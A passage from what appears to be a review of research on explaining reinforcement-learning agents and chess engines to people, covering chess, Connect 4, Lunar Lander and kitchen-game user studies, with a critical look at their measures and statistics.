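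Their explanations come from 10,000 recorded steps. The system divides each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar situations and keeps the common ones. The system then fills in a template to produce the text. For example, a user can ask when an RL agent that adjusts mobile-phone antennas will tilt one up. Part of the answer is that it does so when interference is below medium, throughput is low, and signal strength, signal quality and current tilt are all between low and medium. A percentage after each condition shows how common it is.

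The language model only translates the user's question into a database query. Terra and colleagues tried having three models write the explanations, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. A template avoids these errors in describing the record.

To turn the text into a policy, the system gives every condition c a weight for each action a whose explanation includes it. The version that worked best uses

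w(c, a) = N(c, a) / N(c)

where N(c) is the number of recorded steps that met the condition and N(c, a) is the number of those on which the agent took the action. In a new situation, the program adds up the weights for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition fits, it uses the most similar one.

The researchers can now measure two things. The share of recorded steps on which the program chooses the agent's action shows fidelity. Running the program in the agent's environment shows how well someone would do by following the explanation exactly. For the antennas, the two measures gave opposite rankings:

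| Policy | Same action as the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels per measurement | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Original RL agent | – | 11.08 |

The rules that imitated the agent less closely earned more reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the rules chose the same action as the agent about 73% of the time but earned only about 17% of the highest reward, because a few wrong moves are enough to let the pole fall. Rules for driving a car up a steep hill matched the agent on up to 94% of steps and completed the task at least some of the time. An explanation that describes the agent more accurately is therefore not always a better guide to the task.

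The same approach could separate the two sources of error in the language-model systems. The decision tree's accuracy in the rescue task already measures how well the record fits the agent. A second program could follow only the language model's sentences, and any further drop in accuracy would come from the writing. For a SySLLM summary, someone would first have to decide exactly what turning toward the nearest key means when a wall is in the way. None of these researchers ran such a test on text from a language model.

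Terra and colleagues did not test their explanations on people either. Their program has the exact number at which "low" becomes "medium", which a reader lacks, and it stores all of the roughly 20 conditions in a typical explanation, some of which a reader might forget. A person who tried to control the antennas from the same text would probably do worse.

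## Chess endgames: does a reason teach more than a recommended move?

Das and Chernova had people play chess with explanations and then without them, to test whether they had learned anything. They also included the two control groups that most studies of explanations lack, one that played without help and one that saw recommended moves without reasons.

Das and Chernova explained the chess engine Stockfish, not an RL policy. At the time, Stockfish scored positions with a weighted combination of factors that its programmers had chosen. As Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, it has since switched to a neural network, so the method would need changes to work on the current version. Das and Chernova's group later built explanations from game concepts for Connect 4 and Lunar Lander.

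### From the engine's score to a sentence

A chess engine looks ahead at possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. Stockfish's score combined more than 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has and how much danger the king is in. A value such as "PassedPawns = 0.7" means little to a beginner, so Das and Chernova wrote an algorithm that turns the most important factor into a sentence explaining the move.

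The algorithm first splits the score into its factors. Some factors have larger values than others in almost every position, so it normalizes each value x:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The averages and standard deviations come from 120 randomly generated positions. The algorithm then ranks the factors by their normalized values and uses the top few to fill in a sentence template.

Suppose White's best move pushes a pawn to within one square of the far side of the board, where it will become a queen. These invented values show how the algorithm would find a reason:

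| Factor | Value | Average | Standard deviation | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility (number of legal moves) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Passed pawn (one that can safely advance) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Hanging piece (an undefended enemy piece) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Mobility has the highest value, but it is high in most positions. After normalization, the pawn ranks first, and the template produces something like "Move the pawn forward, because it can then safely reach the other side and become a queen." If the algorithm used the top two factors, it would add that White is threatening an undefended piece.

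The algorithm also produces warnings. If the player proposes a move ranked in the bottom third of all possible moves, the algorithm uses the factors to explain why the move is bad.

A second version, which Das and Chernova call RGA+, adds three facts that the engine's formula doesn't include: whether the move captures a piece, whether it gives check (attacks the enemy king), and whether it leads to a win by checkmate, immediately or soon after. They gave these facts more weight than the engine's factors, so if the pawn move in the example also gave check, RGA+ would mention the check first.

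The sentences come from the engine's own numbers, so they are more closely tied to the system than the Frogger rationales were. But a factor's high value doesn't show that it decided the move. If the pawn was already close to the far side, the pawn's value might be almost as high after a king move, so it wouldn't explain why pushing the pawn was better. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) addresses this by comparing positions that can follow the recommended move with positions that can follow a weaker one.

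### Four groups and 27 games

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk who knew the rules of chess. They removed eight who had either missed a day or won every game, on the assumption that the constant winners were already experts. This is a slightly risky rule, because it could also exclude somebody who won every game thanks to a very good explanation. The remaining 60 people were in four groups:

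- The first group played without any help.
- The second saw the best move highlighted on the board, which is an action-only hint.
- The third saw the highlighted move and a reason based on the engine's factors.
- The fourth saw the highlighted move and a reason from the enriched version.

Everyone played nine games a day against Stockfish for three days in a row. Each game was an endgame with at most 12 pieces on the board, and no position appeared twice. The participants always played White and could win in fewer than five moves with perfect play, but each game stopped after ten moves. Those who had help got it only in the middle three games each day and saw about 18 recommended moves a day.

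The researchers scored only the games without help, so they measured unassisted performance. Their first measure was the win percentage:

win % = 100 × (wins + ½ · draws + ½ · unfinished games) / all games

The second was the quality of each move. In a position with N possible moves, the move ranked k, counting up from the worst, scores 100 × (k − 1) / (N − 1). The best move scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the third-best of 21 scores 90. At the end of each day, people also rated on a five-point scale whether they believed their performance had improved.

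### Wins, moves and self-ratings

The groups did not differ significantly on the first day, but the gaps grew over the next two, and the group with enriched reasons improved the most. In this table, "yes" means that the first group in the comparison did significantly better than the second:

| Comparison | Win percentage | Move quality | Belief that they had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted move vs no help | No | No | No |
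| Engine-based reason vs no help | No | No | Yes, on days 1 and 2 |
| Engine-based reason vs highlighted move | No | No | No |
| Enriched reason vs no help | Yes | Yes | Yes, on all three days |
| Enriched reason vs highlighted move | Yes | No | Yes, on all three days |
| Enriched reason vs engine-based reason | No | No | Yes, on days 2 and 3 |

The engine-based reasons did not significantly improve play over either baseline, no help or a highlighted move. The enriched reasons improved both measures of play compared with no help, but only win percentage compared with the highlighted move. The second comparison isolates what the text added. People may have won more often because they recognized a few decisive moves, without playing better on average, but the difference between the two measures could also be due to chance.

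Highlighted moves alone had no detectable effect, although people saw more than 50 of them. One possible reason is that an engine's best move often depends on a follow-up that a beginner won't find. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) instead tested recommending the move from which a human player is likely to do best. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, these recommendations improved the play of people with low and medium skill while they had the help. Moves chosen this way might therefore be a stronger baseline than the highlighted moves in Das and Chernova's study.

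The self-ratings partly match the results. The group that read enriched reasons played best and was also the most confident that it had improved. It rated its improvement higher than the group that read engine-based reasons did, but the games don't confirm that it improved more. The paper is inconsistent about the engine-based group's ratings. Its table of test results shows that this group gave higher ratings than people without help on the first two days, while the text describes the difference as not significant. If the table is right, people in the engine-based group felt that they were improving although the reasons didn't significantly benefit their play.

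### Which part of the text helped

Only the enriched version, which included facts absent from the engine's formula, produced a significant improvement. Describing the formula accurately was therefore not enough to help people measurably. This makes sense for beginners, who can use the fact that a move leads to checkmate more easily than the fact that it increases mobility.

However, the added facts may also have reflected the engine's choice more accurately than the formula's factors did. Stockfish's formula has no factor for checkmate, but the engine finds checkmates by looking ahead, and every game started from a position that White could win quickly. In many of these positions, the engine presumably recommended a move because it led to checkmate, so a sentence about the pawn or the king's safety would have left out the main reason.

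The comparison between the two groups that read reasons tests the added facts directly, and it showed no significant difference. So although the enriched version beat the baselines and the engine-based version did not, the study does not establish that the added facts caused the improvement. Das and Chernova suspect that a significant difference would have appeared over a longer period, since the gap was growing. That is possible, but the results are also compatible with both kinds of text helping by a similar amount.

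The study was too small to settle this. If its four groups were equal in size, each had 15 people, and with groups that small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed a moderate but useful effect of the engine-based reasons.

Both groups received one reason for each recommended move, but the enriched group sometimes also saw a second sentence announcing a possible checkmate in fewer than three moves. The announcement may have helped by teaching people what a winning position looks like, or by making them look harder at the board. The study could have tested its effect separately by adding a fifth group that saw the announcement without any other reason.

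### Recommended moves with useful and empty text

No one seems to have repeated Das and Chernova's experiment. The closest newer test, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), taught two chess tactics to participants who were also from Mechanical Turk. The tactics were the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants attempted up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help.

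When people made a mistake in practice, they saw the recommended move. One group saw only the move. A second group also saw an uninformative explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests how well people learn from good explanations but doesn't test whether a program can write them.

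They scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Every puzzle took two correct moves to solve. Somebody who solved it without a mistake in 50 seconds would score 0.1.

| Text with the recommended move | Practice score | Test score without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, people who had read informative text did significantly better than those who had read empty text, but not significantly better than those who had seen only the moves. The informative-text group scored 0.129 and the moves-only group 0.110. For somebody who made no mistakes, that difference would mean taking 30 seconds instead of 41. This would be a worthwhile gain if real, but it may be due to chance.

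The empty text is a good control because it takes up attention and sounds like a reason but contains no information. People who read it scored highest in practice and lowest on the test, so a study that measured only assisted performance would have ranked it first. Satisfaction and ratings of how well the agent explained its moves did not differ significantly between the three groups, so these ratings would not have shown which text taught people something.

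The scores have a serious weakness, though, because Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts. To remove people who weren't really trying, they dropped attempts that were unfinished, took longer than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. But some of those people had probably failed because they hadn't learned the tactic, which the test was supposed to measure. The study also had no group that practiced without recommended moves, so it can't show whether any of the help was better than practice alone.

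### Text that contains the solution

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested text written by a language model. The system uses Stockfish to find the best move in a puzzle, the opponent's three best replies and the best answer to each, and so on to the end of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 model then turns this tree of moves into a short description. o3 is instructed to write something that another player can follow, so the result is closer to a plan than to an explanation of the engine's reasons.

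Thirty university students each played 30 puzzles from a children's chess book: ten without text, ten with the book's solution on screen, and ten with the o3 description. The researchers converted the engine's evaluation of the final position into a chance of winning, using a formula in which a three-pawn advantage counts as about 0.75. Perfect play would have averaged 0.722.

| Text on the screen | Against the opponent's best replies | Against the reply the student handled worst |
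|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |

The middle column shows the results when the opponent played the moves the engine predicted. For the last column, the researchers considered up to three replies at each point and followed the one that led to the student's worst result. The o3 text did slightly better than the book in the first case and slightly worse in the second. Both gaps are small compared with the standard deviation between students, which was about 0.13.

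People clearly performed better with either text in front of them, but much of the improvement must have come from the moves the texts contained. One description starts with an instruction to take a piece with the queen, then lists what to do after each reply. Cui and colleagues did not include a group that saw the same moves without sentences, and nobody played after the text was removed. Their study therefore doesn't show that people learned anything or that the wording helped.

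The students missed much of the available benefit. Against the best replies, the o3 description closed 56% of the gap between playing without text and playing perfectly. When o3 played the same puzzles with the same descriptions, it closed the whole gap. The necessary moves were in the text, but people did not always manage to follow them. Errors in the descriptions may have contributed. One description tells the player to take a pawn with the queen, but the piece is actually a knight, and a participant complained about such hallucinations.

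Cui and colleagues compared moves with prose when the players were language models. On a separate set of 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a prose description and 0.851 with the bare tree of moves. A list of relevant chess ideas, such as "fork", did not help (0.611). People may well be different, since they would find the bare tree tedious to read and might remember an idea for longer than a list of moves.

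### Commentary that learners have not tested

Language models now write much more fluent chess commentary than templates can, but researchers have mostly evaluated it without learners. QUEEN, the system by Bhaskar and colleagues, connects a language model to a chess network and explains its own moves. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster and far above the 2071 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model. But when Sol judged both systems' use of chess concepts, it gave QUEEN only 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, though it may have favored its own writing. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that QUEEN can describe tactics that aren't there, so it can recommend the right move and give a false reason for it.

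*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) proposes checking such commentary by splitting it into claims and testing each one with chess software. This is a better way to find errors than asking another language model, which may have the same gaps in its knowledge. However, a comment can pass this check and still teach nothing, for example if it only says that Black has a pawn on a certain square.

Press and Golubev come closer to measuring what a learner would need. They look for properties that occur in positions where the recommended move keeps an advantage and are absent where the advantage is gone, and they test each property on positions the language model has not seen. When simply asked for such properties, Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1% on their measure, because its suggestions often described accidental details of the examples. When the system instead chose from properties it had already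 tested on 200,000 positions, the score rose to 29.6%.

A reason that holds in many positions should be more useful in the next game than one that fits a single board, but Press and Golubev did not test whether people learn from these explanations. They asked 15 titled chess players which of two explanations was better, and the players chose the new method's 59.9% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so even this preference is uncertain. Strong players may also be poor judges of what a beginner will understand.

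### When the help arrives

The largest recent experiment on learning chess from a computer looked at the timing of help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes the study, by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. According to a summary by Glessmer (2026), 216 chess club members trained on a special platform for 12 weeks.

According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the platform, an alert told players at important moments that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. If a player missed the move, the platform showed it and explained why it mattered. Everyone had these alerts and explanations. The only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

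Players with the button did better during training but worse when they had to play without it. Their unassisted performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the group without the button. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers, adds that they pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24% fewer training games. The skill gap remained when the researchers retested players weeks later.

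Both groups read explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Even with a reason attached, giving people the answer led them to learn less than letting them try first. According to Glessmer, both groups still learned more than club members who didn't use the platform.

Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, found another effect of timing. In data on 52,000 online players, computer feedback on games that had gone badly improved later performance, while feedback on successes reduced it. The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

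Das and Chernova highlighted the recommended move before people chose their own, so people could copy it without reading the reason. Shymanski and colleagues showed the move and the reason only after a mistake. Neither study varied the timing, so timing may partly explain the small or uncertain benefit of the text in Das and Chernova's experiment. The same text might teach more if people saw it after trying to find the move themselves.

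## Connect 4 and Lunar Lander: explanations built from game concepts

The chess engine's programmers had already named the factors in its score. An agent trained by RL has no such list, so Das, Chernova and Kim wrote one by hand for *State2Explanation* (2023). They used it to explain a trained agent's moves and tested whether beginners played better after reading the explanations.

The agent was MuZero, an RL system that learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. It played two games. In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping tokens into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. In Lunar Lander, the player guides a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad, choosing at each step to fire the main, left or right engine, or none of them.

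### What counts as a concept

Das and colleagues set three requirements for a concept, which they illustrate with chess. It must come from human knowledge of the game, so "this captures a queen" qualifies but "this has a higher Q-value" does not. It must relate to the goal, as a statement about the king's safety does, so a knight's position alone is not enough. It must also apply to many situations, which allows checkmate but excludes a description of the entire board.

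For Connect 4, the researchers chose five concepts: winning, blocking the opponent's win, taking the center, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. They took the eight Lunar Lander concepts from the game's existing reward function: moving towards the center, slowing down, reducing tilt, touching the ground with the left leg or the right leg, saving main fuel or side fuel, and landing. They wrote rules that determine which concepts apply to each move. Each combination of concepts has one fixed sentence, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance", with nine sentences for Connect 4 and 13 for Lunar Lander.

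The system has no concept for a move that helps only later in the game. In Connect 4, it describes such a move as generic, meaning that it isn't tied to a particular strategy. In the training data, 49% of the 327,638 expert moves had this label. This omission is serious because good players often set up a win several moves ahead, and those are the moves a beginner would most need help to understand.

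Concepts that come from human knowledge also can't teach people anything new about the game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts. The sample is tiny, but grandmasters would have gained little from a list of standard ideas.

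### Matching a move to its sentence

Das and colleagues trained a joint embedding to choose sentences. One network converts the game before and after a move into a list of numbers, and another converts a sentence into a list of the same length. Both lists are coordinates in the same space, and training brings each move close to its matching sentence.

The training data paired every move with its correct sentence and several wrong ones. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

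L = (1/N) Σ (‖s − e‖ − y)²

Here s is the position of the move, e is the position of the sentence, and ‖s − e‖ is the distance between them. The target y is 0 for a matched pair and 1 for a mismatched pair, and N is the number of pairs.

The real lists contain 16 numbers for Connect 4 and eight for Lunar Lander, but this invented example uses two. Suppose a move that makes three in a row is at (0.2, 0.5). The correct sentence is at (0.5, 0.9), and a wrong sentence about blocking the opponent is at (0.2, 0.7).

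| Pair | Distance | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move and correct sentence | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 | 0 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Move and wrong sentence | √(0² + 0.2²) = 0.2 | 1 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The average loss is 0.445. To explain a move, the system picks the nearest sentence and puts the action at the front, so here it would pick the wrong sentence. If training changed the distances to 0.1 for the correct sentence and 0.9 for the wrong one, the system would pick the correct sentence, and the average loss would fall to 0.01.

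On moves not used in training, the nearest sentence was the correct one about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander. The Connect 4 errors mostly involved blocking the opponent and making a blocked three in a row.

The Lunar Lander result is less impressive than it sounds. The 13 sentences differ only in which engine is firing, which legs are touching the ground and whether the lander has landed, and the network receives this information almost directly as input. Twelve of the sentences also claim that the action moves the lander towards the center, slows it down and reduces its tilt, which can't all be true at every step. For example, the sentence for doing nothing in mid-air lists slowing down as a reason, but a falling lander with its engines off speeds up. Near-perfect retrieval therefore means only that the network reproduced the researchers' labels, whether or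 not the sentences were true.

The sentences don't draw on MuZero's calculations either. As with the Frogger rationales, two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. The system can link the explanations more closely to the agent's behavior by giving it extra reward during training when a move matches a concept. With the extra reward, a Connect 4 agent reached a similar win rate in about 200,000 fewer training steps. Even after this training, the concepts in an explanation may not have determined the particular move.

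### Shortening the Lunar Lander text

A Lunar Lander agent acts many times in quick succession, and the full text repeats nearly the same reasons each time. Das and colleagues shortened it in two ways. Filtering removes concepts that don't matter immediately, and grouping combines a repeated pattern of steps into one instruction. This example, adapted from theirs, shows the text for a lander that is near the center but wobbling:

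| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full, step 1 | Fire the left engine, because this moves the lander towards the center, slows it down to avoid a crash, reduces its tilt and saves main fuel. |
| Full, steps 2–4 | The same four reasons each time, for the right, left and right engines |
| Filtered, step 1 | Fire the left engine, because this reduces tilt. |
| Filtered and grouped, steps 1–4 | For the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt. |

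Roughly a hundred words become 14. The short version also gives the reader a plan for several steps, which the full text never does.

An expert decided what to filter out by looking at graphs of the trained agent's flights and finding the points where it began to correct its course. For example, the agent started firing its left engine when its horizontal position reached 0.15 in the game's units, so the text mentions position only beyond that point. The filtered text is probably more faithful than the full text because it mentions a problem only when the agent seems to respond to it.

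However, the thresholds depend on one expert's reading of the graphs. The limits for tilt are −0.05 and 0.01, and it isn't obvious why a lander may lean five times further one way than the other. Das and colleagues checked how many concepts other thresholds would remove, but not whether people would learn more or less from the resulting text.

### Connect 4: better scores after reading concepts

The two user studies had the same design. Beginners recruited on Mechanical Turk played two practice games and three scored games. They then stepped through the trained agent's moves in three games of Connect 4 or one of Lunar Lander, with a different kind of text for each group. Finally, they played three more scored games without any text, so both studies measured unassisted performance.

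The score for a game was the average reward per action:

score = Σ R(s, a) / N

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and N is the number of actions the person took. The researchers compared how much each group's score changed between the first three scored games and the last three.

The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups of 15. One group read concept sentences chosen by the network, and another read sentences chosen directly by the researchers' rules, which are correct by definition.

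| Text shown with the agent's moves | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | 0.222 |
| The move only | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The move and its value compared with other moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
| Concept sentence chosen by the network | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Concept sentence chosen by the rules | 0.256 | 0.318 |

The groups differed significantly overall (F(4, 70) = 8.56, p < 0.001). People who read the network's sentences improved significantly more than those given no text (t(70) = 3.08, p < 0.05), the move alone (t(70) = 3.25, p < 0.05) or the values (t(70) = 4.03, p < 0.01). They improved about as much as those who read the rule-chosen sentences.

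These statistics don't quite match the table, whose averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 6.4. On those figures, the overall result would still be significant, and the rule-chosen sentences would still do significantly better than no text and the move alone. The network-chosen sentences' advantage over those two conditions would narrowly miss significance on the researchers' own test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. So the evidence that concept sentences can raise this score is reasonably good, but it is weaker for the sentences the network chose.

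Even the group without text watched the agent play, so the comparison is a good test of what text adds to a demonstration. But because everyone saw a demonstration, the study can't show whether watching the agent was better than spending the same time practicing.

### Lunar Lander: only the shortest text worked

The Lunar Lander study had 105 people in seven groups, again with 15 in each. The starting position and initial push varied from game to game but were the same for every participant.

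| Text shown with the agent's actions | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.051 | 0.191 |
| The action only | −0.049 | 0.136 |
| The action and its value compared with other actions | −0.067 | 0.211 |
| Full concept text | −0.043 | 0.192 |
| Filtered | 0.034 | 0.190 |
| Grouped | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Filtered and grouped | 0.156 | 0.182 |

The groups again differed significantly (F(6, 98) = 3.67, p < 0.01). Participants given the text that was both filtered and grouped did better than those given no text (t(98) = 3.15, p < 0.05), the action alone (t(98) = 3.35, p < 0.05), the values (t(98) = 3.59, p < 0.01) or the full concept text (t(98) = 3.19, p < 0.05). No other version significantly beat the baselines.

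The results don't establish Das and colleagues' conclusion that using both kinds of shortening is crucial. The average improvement was 0.100 with grouping alone and 0.156 with both, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. With 15 people per group, the study had little chance of detecting a difference that small. Grouping may well provide most of the benefit, and it is easier to automate because it doesn't need an expert to set thresholds.

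### Correct sentences and useful sentences

Retrieval accuracy, meaning how often the network chose the sentence the researchers considered correct, was a poor predictor of which text would help. The Lunar Lander network almost always chose correctly, yet people who read the full sentences did no better than people who read nothing. In Connect 4, the network chose the wrong sentence about 14% of the time while helping to train an agent, but its text helped about as much as error-free text.

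The full Lunar Lander text probably failed because it hardly changed from one step to the next. A reader who sees the same three reasons for firing an engine and for leaving it off can't learn from them when to do which. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn a similar idea into a method for choosing concepts automatically. They consider a concept relevant if, without it, an agent would confuse states that require different actions. They measure the difference between two states as

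D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

where the maximum runs over the possible actions a. Their algorithm looks for a small set of concepts such that any two states with the same concepts have a low D. In the grid with the key and the door, "has the key" would be a good choice, because the agent should head for the door with the key and for the key without it. A concept that is true everywhere doesn't separate any states, and "slows the lander down" comes close to that.

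Raman and colleagues trained agents that choose their actions using only the selected concepts. In MiniGrid, these agents earned 28% more reward than agents whose concepts came from the best of the simpler selection methods. An explanation based on such concepts would be much more likely to reflect how the agent chooses its actions than one added to MuZero afterwards. However, the evaluation involved no people, and a concept that an agent needs may be too obvious to be worth telling a person.

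The Connect 4 result is weak evidence that wrong sentences are harmless. The 14% error rate doesn't come from the games that participants watched, so they may have seen more or fewer errors. The groups were also small. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the network's text could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.23 points worse than the rule-chosen text to 0.14 points better. Its advantage over no text was only 0.25 points, so errors could have removed most of the potential benefit without the study detecting it. Errors might do little damage in this setting partly because people could still see the agent's real move on the board.

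### A score based on the concepts people had read about

The Connect 4 score gives points for the same concepts that the sentences describe:

| Result of the move | Points |
|---|---|
| Win | 10 |
| Block the opponent's win | 5 |
| Take the center | 1 |
| Make three in a row | 1 |
| Make three in a row that is already blocked | 0 |
| None of these | 0 |

Das and colleagues chose these values by testing which ones worked well for training an agent. When they are used to measure how well a person plays, a loser can score higher than a winner. Suppose one player wins in ten moves, including one in the center and one that makes three in a row. The score is (10 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 1.2. Another player loses after 12 moves but blocks the opponent three times and plays in the center three times, for a score of (15 + 3) / 12 = 1.5. A player who is good at preventing threats also has fewer chances to earn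 points for blocking them.

The concept readers' advantage of about 0.25 points per move is equivalent to one extra block every 20 moves. They may have become better players, or they may have learned to look for the patterns in the sentences without winning more often. The paper reports win rates for the trained agents but not for the participants. The participants played against a well-trained MuZero agent, so most beginners probably lost most of their games anyway.

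A fairer measure would use a solver, a program that calculates the value of every possible move. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses one to count how often players choose the best column in Four in a Row, another name for Connect 4. It describes extending or blocking the most visible line as a typical beginner's habit that can lead players to miss threats several moves ahead. The sentences and the score in the Connect 4 study both encourage this habit to some extent. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also scored Connect 4 players by how many of their moves were optimal. Running the participants' recorded games through a solver would show whether those who read the concept explanations had really improved.

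The Lunar Lander score has the same problem in a milder form. It uses the game's own rewards, including 100 points for landing, and a player needs to control position, speed and tilt to land. But a player who comes down slowly and upright before crashing can score higher than one who falls out of control. The paper doesn't report how often participants landed, and beginners may rarely have managed it. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing a joystick version of the game without help landed at the goal only 14% of the time.

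The results for the full Lunar Lander text partly answer this objection. That text included position, speed and tilt at almost every step, but people's scores did not rise. Telling people what earns points was therefore not enough, and the shortened text must have given them something more, perhaps a better idea of when to correct their position, speed or tilt.

### Twenty minutes, and everyone felt they had improved

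Each study took about 20 minutes on average, including the demonstration and the participant's eight games, so people played the final games within minutes of reading the text. These results can't show whether people remembered the concepts the next day. The chess study, by contrast, lasted three days.

They also can't show whether the readers would have stayed ahead. Guo and colleagues had 12 people play at least 11 games of Four in a Row without explanations, and all 12 chose the solver's best column more often in their last three games than in their first three. In the Connect 4 study, people without text did not improve, but they played only eight games. Concept sentences may give beginners a lasting advantage, or they may only help them learn sooner what they would have learned from a few more games.

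Participants' opinions were no guide to whether the text helped. Most people in every group agreed that their play had improved, but the average score fell in three of the five Connect 4 groups and four of the seven Lunar Lander groups. People who read any kind of text also tended to agree that it had improved their understanding of the game.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. While solving a puzzle, 111 people could chat with a language model that knew the best move, and 100 others played alone. The people with the chat finished that puzzle with an average of 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those who played alone. On two later puzzles without the chat, their lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.25 discs, but they still rated their own success significantly higher than the other group did.

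People tended to do better on the later puzzles if more of the language model's replies had described the position (a correlation of 0.23), and worse if more had given the best move (−0.24). This fits the Connect 4 result, where concept sentences helped and the move alone did not. But people in the Othello study chose what to ask, and those who kept asking for the answer may have been less interested in learning the game to begin with.

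## A virtual kitchen: one-sentence tips taken from a trained policy

In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) looked for the one thing people most needed to change about how they played a kitchen game. Their algorithm compares a trained policy with records of people's play and produces a single tip, such as "Server should cook twice". The concept sentences for Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, by contrast, describe whatever the agent does, including moves the reader would have made anyway. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani also worked on the 12-week chess study.

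The main experiments had 2,328 participants, compared with 60 in Das and Chernova's chess study, and provide some of the best evidence that a sentence derived from an RL policy can improve people's performance. But the sentence is advice, and no group in the experiments received a reason for it.

### Four burgers, with and without a chef

The player manages a kitchen that has to produce four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, a worker has to chop the meat, another (or the same one) cooks it, and then someone plates it. Whenever a worker is free, the player can assign a task or leave the worker idle. The workers differ in how many steps they need:

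| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players don't see this table, so they learn how long a worker takes on a task by assigning it. Nothing in the game is random, so the same decisions always lead to the same result.

In the fully staffed kitchen, the fastest possible solution takes 20 steps. The chef cooks three burgers and the sous-chef cooks one. The server never cooks, and at one point has to stand idle while a burger still needs cooking, to be free to plate another.

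In the understaffed version, the chef has left. Cooking all four burgers would keep the sous-chef busy for 32 steps, so the server has to help despite being slow. The best time is 34 steps, and according to Bastani and colleagues, players can reach it only if each worker cooks two burgers. Players who have just learned never to let the server cook may find this hard to accept.

### Estimating what a tip would gain

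A tip ρ has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A person who follows it exactly has a new policy, which combines the tip with their old habits:

(π ⊕ ρ)(s) = a if the condition holds in state s, and π(s) otherwise

Here π is the person's own policy and a is the action in the tip. The best tip produces the combined policy with the highest total reward. In the kitchen, each step subtracts one point, so the highest reward means the shortest time.

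Records of past play can't show how well a combined policy would do, because the recorded players weren't following the tip. A player who follows it will soon reach situations that the records may not contain. Testing every candidate tip on new players would measure this directly, but would cost far too much.

Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that people would pass through much the same states with the tip as without it. The gain from a tip is then approximately

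gain(ρ) ≈ (1/k) Σ [ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) ]

The sum covers every recorded decision where the tip's condition holds, b is the action the person took, and k is the number of recorded runs. Q* is an action's Q-value, assuming perfect play afterwards. Each kind of mistake is therefore weighted by how much it lowers the Q-value, multiplied by how often people make it.

The grid with the key, the door and the pit shows why the cost matters. Suppose that 100 people have played it and all of them have fetched the key from the top left corner. The trained agent then goes right. Sixty people go down instead, which is just as short. The other 40 go right, but four of them then step down into the pit. Two tips could correct these departures from the agent's policy:

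| Tip | Runs changed | Q* of the person's action | Q* of the tip's action | Average gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: With the key, go right from the corner | 60 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
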